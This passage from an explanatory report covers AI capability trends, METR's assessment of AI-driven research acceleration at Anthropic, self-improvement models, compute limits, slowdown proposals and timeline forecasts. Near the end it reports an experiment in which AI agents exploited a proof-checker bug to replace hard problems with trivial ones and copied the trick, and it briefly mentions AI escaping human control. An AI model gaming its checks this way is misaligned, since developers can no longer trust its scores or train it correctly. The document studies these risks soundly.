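The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, to jointly estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Suppose one model scores 90 percent on an easy test and 20 percent on a hard one, and a second model takes only the hard test and scores 40 percent. The second model is probably more capable. With enough overlapping results, Epoch can place old and new models on one scale even if they have no test in common.

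Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four capability measures it checked, including the index and METR's time horizon. The best explanation was the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models started with a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

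A point on an AI capability index has no natural size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this undermines most claims about the pace of AI. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether gaining ten points near the top of an AI index is as large an improvement as gaining ten near the bottom. If points near the top represent smaller improvements, models that gain them twice as fast might be improving no faster than before.

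Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are in hours, but they have a similar problem. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks counts as one doubling, and so does going from one-month to two-month tasks, even if the second step is far harder or easier. To estimate when post-scarcity could arrive, it would be more useful to know which paid tasks AI can do and what each costs, but neither measure converts directly into that.

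Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI. Todd's best guess is that it gives more weight to programming and to agentic tasks, in which the AI carries out a series of actions by itself. On this version, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months' worth of progress in two months. Todd thought it was too early to call this an acceleration. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or spending unusually heavily on training. METR has since tested the last explanation with Anthropic's internal data.

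### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how fast an AI company is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

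METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is mostly the growth of AECI scores:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
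| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

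METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration isn't real, and 1.4 may be more accurate. The 1.4 figure may also be more relevant to the transition, which depends on the best AI available from anyone.

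METR also made a rough guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens one of Todd's explanations, but it thought other factors had helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Some forecasters have already brought their dates forward because of the assessment.

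Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose where removals affected its conclusions, and it admits that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

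Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capability and safety work. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised removals.

Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI speeds up its research was already close to METR's. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"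 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

The evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is much better than the evidence for any exact speedup factor. Even the lowest estimate is above 1, and Epoch found faster progress with different tests. But progress 1.1 times as fast would hardly change a forecast, while progress 2.9 times as fast would cut any wait that depends only on measured capability by almost two thirds.

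### The dispute over productivity reports

AI researchers say that AI makes them far more productive. In surveys that Todd cites, Anthropic's researchers put the gain at about 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 times with Mythos Preview. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), informal reports had reached about 12 times by autumn.

There are good reasons to discount such numbers. In a trial from early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value, because AI leads people to do extra tasks that are now easy but weren't worth doing before. For example,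 a researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take hasn't necessarily learned ten times as much.

The 2025 trial is out of date, though, and METR has had trouble repeating it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. The results therefore leave out those who expect to gain most from AI, and probably understate its benefit.

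Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the gain using what people produce instead of what they report. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning experiments. If research needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. Since code output rose eightfold, either the proportions are less rigid than that, or people are producing a lot of code that adds little.

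Kwa leans towards the former. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, researchers' output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Other elasticities give nearly the same result. With a lower elasticity, code is less useful without other work, but an eightfold rise in code then implies that coding has become far faster, which leaves more time for everything else.

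The weak point of this estimate is the quality of the code. In METR's early trial, people wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had AI. If AI makes code 1.8 times as long for the same function, the gain in output falls from 2.8 times to about 2.1. If half of what remains is barely useful, it falls to about 1.5. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

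Cotra, who also works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, works backwards from its result. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and AI researchers directly speed up only the improvement in algorithms. She estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, since the required gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithms. She then allows for the easiest ideas running out and arrives at about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff report.

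That match depends heavily on the pace having doubled. If it has risen only 1.4 times, as METR estimates for all developers, then by the same reasoning algorithms must be improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and researchers must be working about three times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate and far below what staff report. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the pace has increased, and most of the evidence that might settle it is hidden.

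### What faster progress on tests means for the transition

Most paid work is messier than METR's tests, with vague instructions, changing criteria for success and results that depend partly on what other people think. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. For example, a program can pass every automatic test but be too badly organised to maintain.

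Work that depends on other people is particularly hard to test. An architect has to find out what a client wants, persuade a planning officer and deal with a builder who has misread the drawings. A test with full instructions and no client leaves out most of that. METR's time horizons don't include any physical work, so they can't show whether robots are getting better at laying bricks or lifting patients.

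Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the horizon in software, that field is two years behind with both doubling every 3.6 months, or almost four years behind with both doubling every seven months. If the trend in the slower field continues, such a gap would only delay automation. The trend might not continue if progress there depends on data or feedback that is hard to collect.

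The case for an earlier transition is therefore strongest for work that resembles the tests. Software, data analysis and some kinds of research will probably become cheap sooner than expected from the seven-month trend. The effect on housing and personal care depends on everything else that has to happen before they become cheap.

Suppose AI needs six more years of progress at its earlier pace before it can do nearly all computer work, and that robots, construction and wide adoption then take another ten years. METR's different estimates would change the total as follows:

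| Pace compared with the earlier period | Years of AI progress | Years in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 1.9 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | 12.1 |

On these assumptions, doubling the pace cuts about three years from the sixteen-year wait for the transition. The wait could shrink by much more if better AI also shortened the other ten years. Evidence of that would have to come from measurements such as the cost of training a robot for a new job or the time it takes to build a house.

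## What could make progress accelerate, slow down or stop

Any estimate of when post-scarcity could arrive assumes a future pace of AI progress, and that pace could change. Progress could speed up because AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. It could slow down if chips, electricity, data or money run short, or if governments or AI companies decide to slow it.

### Research that speeds itself up

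Economists often treat research as a contest between effort and difficulty. More researchers find more ideas, but they find the easy ones first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a well-known model of this contest, by Jones, to AI:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. R is research effort, λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate of A. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled, unless effort rises.

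While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring just to maintain the pace. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling A lets those computers do twice as much research. R then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table gives an example of each, and in both the first doubling takes six months.

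| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% less time than the one before | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the same time | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% more time than the one before | 10.1 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.9 years, which can't happen in reality, so something outside the equation would have to stop them. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Automating AI research may therefore not be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" do so.

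### How strong the loop is now

AI does only part of the research today, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much each better model helps. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort (λ ÷ β in the equation above)
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
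- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research to sustain itself, a model that scores seven points higher must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

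So far, the actual gain per point seems to be less than 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over those 16 points, even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview would work out to only about 9 percent per point, and Kwa's central guess of 2.5 times gives about 6 percent. Reaching 15 percent would have required a gain of about 12 times. Some people informally reported gains that large by autumn, but with stronger models.

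The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

All four rates come from published estimates, and at six times a year the loop would already be close to sustaining itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

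Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. That seems the best reading, since the reported productivity figures are more likely to be too high than too low. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points are probably worth more than the first. In one comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 Claude models.

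### Loops through chips and investment

Besides improving software, AI can speed up its own development by helping to design chips and by earning money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the condition more simply as every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returning more than a dollar of output.

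Loops that are too weak on their own can therefore be strong enough together. By the figures above, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56. The total has to exceed 1, so investment in chips and data would have to supply more than about 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated that part. AI has had little measurable effect on GDP so far, which suggests that the loop through the whole economy is weak, but investors already give AI companies more money when their models improve.

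In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. The six years depend on the simulation's assumptions and start only once software research is fully automated, so they don't give a date for post-scarcity.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration by itself once AI does the research: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because new chips need new equipment and often new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the software loop, which needs neither, could produce far more advanced AI within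 months on existing computers. That forecast relies on evidence that AI software improves faster than research effort grows, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume that the two grow equally fast.

### Whether a shortage of experiments breaks the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power both to generate ideas and to test them. In 2024, about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A company could soon have ten times as many of these AI systems but not ten times as many chips for their experiments.

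If thinking and experiments matter equally, a tenfold increase in thinking with no increase in experiments makes research effort 3.2 times as large when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. When the elasticity is 0.5, research effort becomes only 1.8 times as large, and no number of AI researchers could more than double it.

Even in the milder case, where the elasticity is 1, only half of any proportional increase in thinking carries over into research effort, so a λ of 0.6 works like a λ of 0.3. That is less than the β of 0.4 in the top row of the first table, so progress in that row would slow down instead of accelerating. Better AI might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or finding ways to run them on smaller models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues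 call the results inconclusive.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough. In their model, higher output also funds further research, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can't rely on this. Limited computing power for experiments is therefore a serious threat to an explosion in software progress alone, and a smaller threat to a slower acceleration that also includes progress in chips.

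New algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If algorithms inherently help larger models more, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use. But companies may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have bigger computers. If so, they could look instead for algorithms that don't need them.

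Some research also takes time however many chips there are. If a project consists of 20 one-week experiments and each depends on the result of the one before, it takes 20 weeks with ten researchers or ten million. Standard models leave out this limit, so in them enough researchers can produce progress at any speed (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Many AI researchers working at once would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is hard when they are copies of one model with the same biases.

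Faster chips and better tools for coordinating AI agents would raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, a technological explosion happens as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer or is replaced by steady growth at a higher rate. Trammell still expects automated research to cause an explosion, but thinks the usual evidence can't show when it will happen, because hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

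A short acceleration could also end by itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Progress is rapid until that process costs almost nothing, but by then the total cost has only halved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. An intelligence explosion of that kind might make software free years earlier but hardly change when housing becomes cheap.

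### Chips, electricity and money

Knowing what AI progress has depended on so far helps in estimating how much a shortage could delay it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), identifies three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these trends have multiplied effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by about 11 each year.

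Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by about the end of the decade. If one or more of the trends weakened, it would take longer:

| What changes | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 times | 2.9 | none |
| Algorithms improve at half speed | 6.5 times | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Spending on hardware stops growing | 4.5 times | 4.6 | 1.7 |
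| Both of these | 2.6 times | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times | 17 | 14 |

The fourth row may be more realistic than the third, because algorithms would probably improve more slowly if companies had fewer new chips for experiments. Nobody knows what AI could do after a thousandfold increase, so the table is more useful for comparing causes of delay than for predicting a date.

The supply of chips is still growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity multiplies by 3.3 each year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that newly sold capacity was growing by a factor of only about 2.5 a year. If growth in total capacity slowed to that rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about five months longer.

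Data centres also need electricity and land. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States, and cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion. But even if the major AI firms had lost all $85 billion from the roughly $300 billion they committed in 2025, and replaced none of it, capacity growing 2.5-fold a year would have made up the loss in just over four months.

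A lasting power shortage would delay AI progress far more than cancelled projects would, because it would reduce the growth rate of computing power. If AI companies could get no additional electricity, they could increase their computing power only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Assuming that chips improve as quickly per unit of electricity as they do per dollar, the delay would be 1.7 years for each thousandfold increase, the same as if spending stopped growing.

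If AI spending keeps growing at its current rate, money will probably run short within a few years. If the $300 billion spent in 2025 grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach $29 trillion in 2030, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. Spending growth has to slow by then unless AI makes the economy much larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as running out of GDP.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 could bring that slowdown forward. AI developers fund most of their spending with investors' money, not revenue, and lower share prices make that money more expensive to raise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market debuts that could set records, though OpenAI had postponed its own until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

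Suppose a fall in share prices stops hardware spending from growing for two years, after which it grows as before. Effective compute would end up about nine months behind, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If a lack of money also stopped all research on algorithms and chips, the delay would be the full two years. A fall in share prices can therefore postpone the transition, but only a permanent loss of confidence would delay it by much more than two years.

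### Running out of data

Large language models learn mostly from human-written text, and developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own output can make it worse. But AI can also produce many attempts at a problem and learn from the best ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a lack of data may slow progress without stopping it.

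The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. If data accounted for half of it and progress in data stopped, algorithms would improve at half speed, which would add roughly 0.8 years to the time needed for a thousandfold increase.

The delay would probably be longer for work that post-scarcity depends on. A computer can pick out the best of a thousand programs, but it can't easily tell from simulations which way of bathing a frail patient would feel safe to them. Robots would have to collect some of that data in real homes and in real time.

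### Whether progress could stop near human level

Nobody can estimate the delay from a missing scientific idea in the same way. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods will not reach human-level AI without additions. Current models still struggle to keep learning after training, to work with very long contexts and to make reliable decisions in changing situations. These weaknesses have shrunk with each generation of models, but fixing one of them might require a completely new approach.

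Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suggests another limit. AI learns from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones. Suppose someone trained a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI has to find new concepts through experiments, its progress beyond human knowledge may depend on how quickly chemicals react and organisms grow.

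Recent results in mathematics are some evidence against a ceiling at human level. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science, with a computer-checked proof. Lerchner could reply that a proof may combine existing concepts in a new way. But such a ceiling would matter less for post-scarcity than for superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. People already know how to build houses and grow food, so machines that matched them at this work and cost less would be enough.

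AI progress could also stall if developers can't tell whether their systems are improving. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If developers had used the checker's scores to train the agents, they would have rewarded exploiting the bug. Reliable scores will be harder to obtain once AI does work that people can't check.

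The rising difficulty of research seems less likely to cause a plateau. It now takes about 18 times as many researchers to improve computer chips at their historical rate as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. The additional researchers would speed up only the thinking, though, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

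A plateau in AI capabilities wouldn't stop existing AI from getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Legal advice and software could become almost free even if no model ever surpassed today's best. But lower costs wouldn't let AI renovate houses if it still couldn't control a robot well enough to do the work.

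Any estimate of how long a plateau would last is mostly guesswork, but the delay to post-scarcity would also depend on what happened during it. In the earlier example, AI needed six more years of progress, and robots, construction and adoption took another ten. A ten-year plateau partway through the first six would raise the total from 16 years to 26 if nothing else progressed in the meantime. If engineers kept improving robots and firms kept adopting the AI they had, much of the later work would be done by the time the plateau ended, and the delay might be only a few years.

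### Slowing down on purpose

Until September 2026, the leading AI companies mostly competed to develop AI faster. On 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day that AI development should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest developers as putting safety ahead of growth.

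Amodei wants AI capabilities to improve slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up, with independent auditors checking that companies meet safety standards. He didn't ask for a halt. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, quotes him as saying that "progress will still seem fast".

Suppose AI is now improving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and would need three more years at that pace to do nearly all computer work. Returning to the earlier pace would stretch that to six years and delay the transition by up to three. A two-year pause would delay it by two years at most. If companies stopped research on algorithms for two years but kept installing more and better chips, they would be only about 11 months behind once research resumed. A pause meant to gain two years would therefore have to cover chips too.

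The main argument for slowing down is that safety research, courts and voters need more time than fast AI progress allows. If AI escaped human control or a few people used it to seize power, abundance might never reach most people. The main argument against is that people who are ill or poor would wait longer for help. Slowing down is also hard in practice, because a company that does it alone loses customers and investors to its rivals. Huamani and Chan note that the companies' proposals depend on others joining in and, to some extent, on regulation. They list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

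A law could solve part of that problem by binding every American developer at once, and some bills before the US Congress would require a slowdown. Trump's opposition matters here too, because a bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law's effect on post-scarcity would depend on what it restricted. A ban on superintelligence alone might hardly delay it, since machines don't have to outperform whole organisations to farm, build and nurse. Limits on using AI to do AI research would remove most of the possible acceleration, while a freeze on data centres would slow both research and everyday use of AI.

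An American law wouldn't bind China, and much of the resistance to slowing AI down comes from the fear that China would take the lead. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), the risk of an AI catastrophe was in September at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

The most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. In the post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030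 without it. They recommend the plan rather than predict it, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

A ten-year delay to superintelligence could delay post-scarcity by much less than ten years. If robot production, construction and adoption took ten years and could start only after superintelligence arrived, the deal would move post-scarcity from 2040 to 2050. But the deal lets companies keep improving AI gradually, so during the 2030s they could already be using systems just short of superintelligence to build robots and factories.

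The AI Futures Project argues for the plan on the grounds that a race would probably end in human extinction or leave a tiny group in permanent control. Whether the plan is worth the wait depends on how much it reduces that risk. Suppose racing has an 80 percent chance of bringing post-scarcity in 2040 and otherwise never brings it, while the slower route, if it succeeds, brings it in 2050. By 2140, racing would give 80 expected years of post-scarcity (0.8 × 100). The slower route would match that with an 89 percent chance of success (0.89 × 90). Counting a thousand years from 2040, it would need only an 81 percent chance. Someone who is 75 now might not live to see 2050, and could reasonably reject this way of counting.

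The deal might not hold. Both governments would have to trust that they could find secret AI projects, and each would have a strong reason to cheat if it believed the other was cheating. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, is very uncertain whether the plan is feasible or even desirable, and asks others to write competing scenarios in the same detail. If the deal collapsed in 2035, many well-equipped companies might race instead of a few, and superintelligence could then arrive long before 2040.

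## Forecasts of when AI will reach key milestones, and their record

Hardly anyone publishes a dated forecast of post-scarcity, but many people forecast when AI will reach milestones on the way to it. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier, some by years. How much this should change expectations about when post-scarcity will arrive depends on what they are forecasting and how accurate earlier forecasts have been.

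### What the forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, uses three main milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI |
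| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two compare what a company would lose, so a company could pass either and still employ people. The third would allow AI to do all office work, but it leaves out physical work. In the earlier example of a sixteen-year wait for the transition, the third comes about six years in.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review attributes this 69-year gap to the extra time that deployment takes. But the survey told respondents to consider whether full automation was feasible and to ignore adoption, so the wording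 of the questions probably explains much of the gap. People seem to give later dates when they picture whole occupations than when they picture tasks.

Forecasts also differ in their assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies will slow it down should expect later dates.

A median can also differ a lot from the most likely year. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. When a forecast includes such late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so a scenario set in that year shows faster progress than its author's median forecast.

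### How one group's dates moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario of this kind published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

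AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, which was behind *AI 2027*. This was in large part because the new model assumed AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding.

The new model relied on METR's time horizon. A forecaster had to choose how quickly the horizon doubles and how long a task AI must complete with 80 percent reliability to count as an automated coder. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also cut the required task length from three years of work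 to one.

Opus 4.6 could do one-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. If the doubling time stayed constant, getting from there to three working years would take 5.8 years on his old estimate, and getting to one working year would take 3.7 years on the new one. About three quarters of that difference comes from the doubling time, which METR can measure. The rest comes from the required length, which is a matter of judgment. (His actual median was earlier than either calculation implies, presumably because the model allows the doublings themselves to get faster.)

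By August the group had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level an automated coder might earn. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

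The simple version of this second method needs only three numbers. If AI makes programmers g times as fast, the method assumes that g − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that g was 2, that g − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a g of 20. So g − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other inputs give other dates:

| Speed of programmers with AI, August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder arrives |
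|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The 1.2 is the upper end of what METR found in its trial with programmers, and the 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. People have long disputed which is closer to the truth, but the choice makes a difference of only about 20 months here, while the transition might take decades.

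Using the full model and all three methods, Kokotajlo arrived at a median of November 2027 and Lifland at January 2030. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

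The group also checks its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario fits into 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the figure to about 75 percent. The extent to which AI was speeding up AI research lagged well behind most other measures, and this lag was consistent with the more cautious assumption of December 2025.

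### The revision of 10 November

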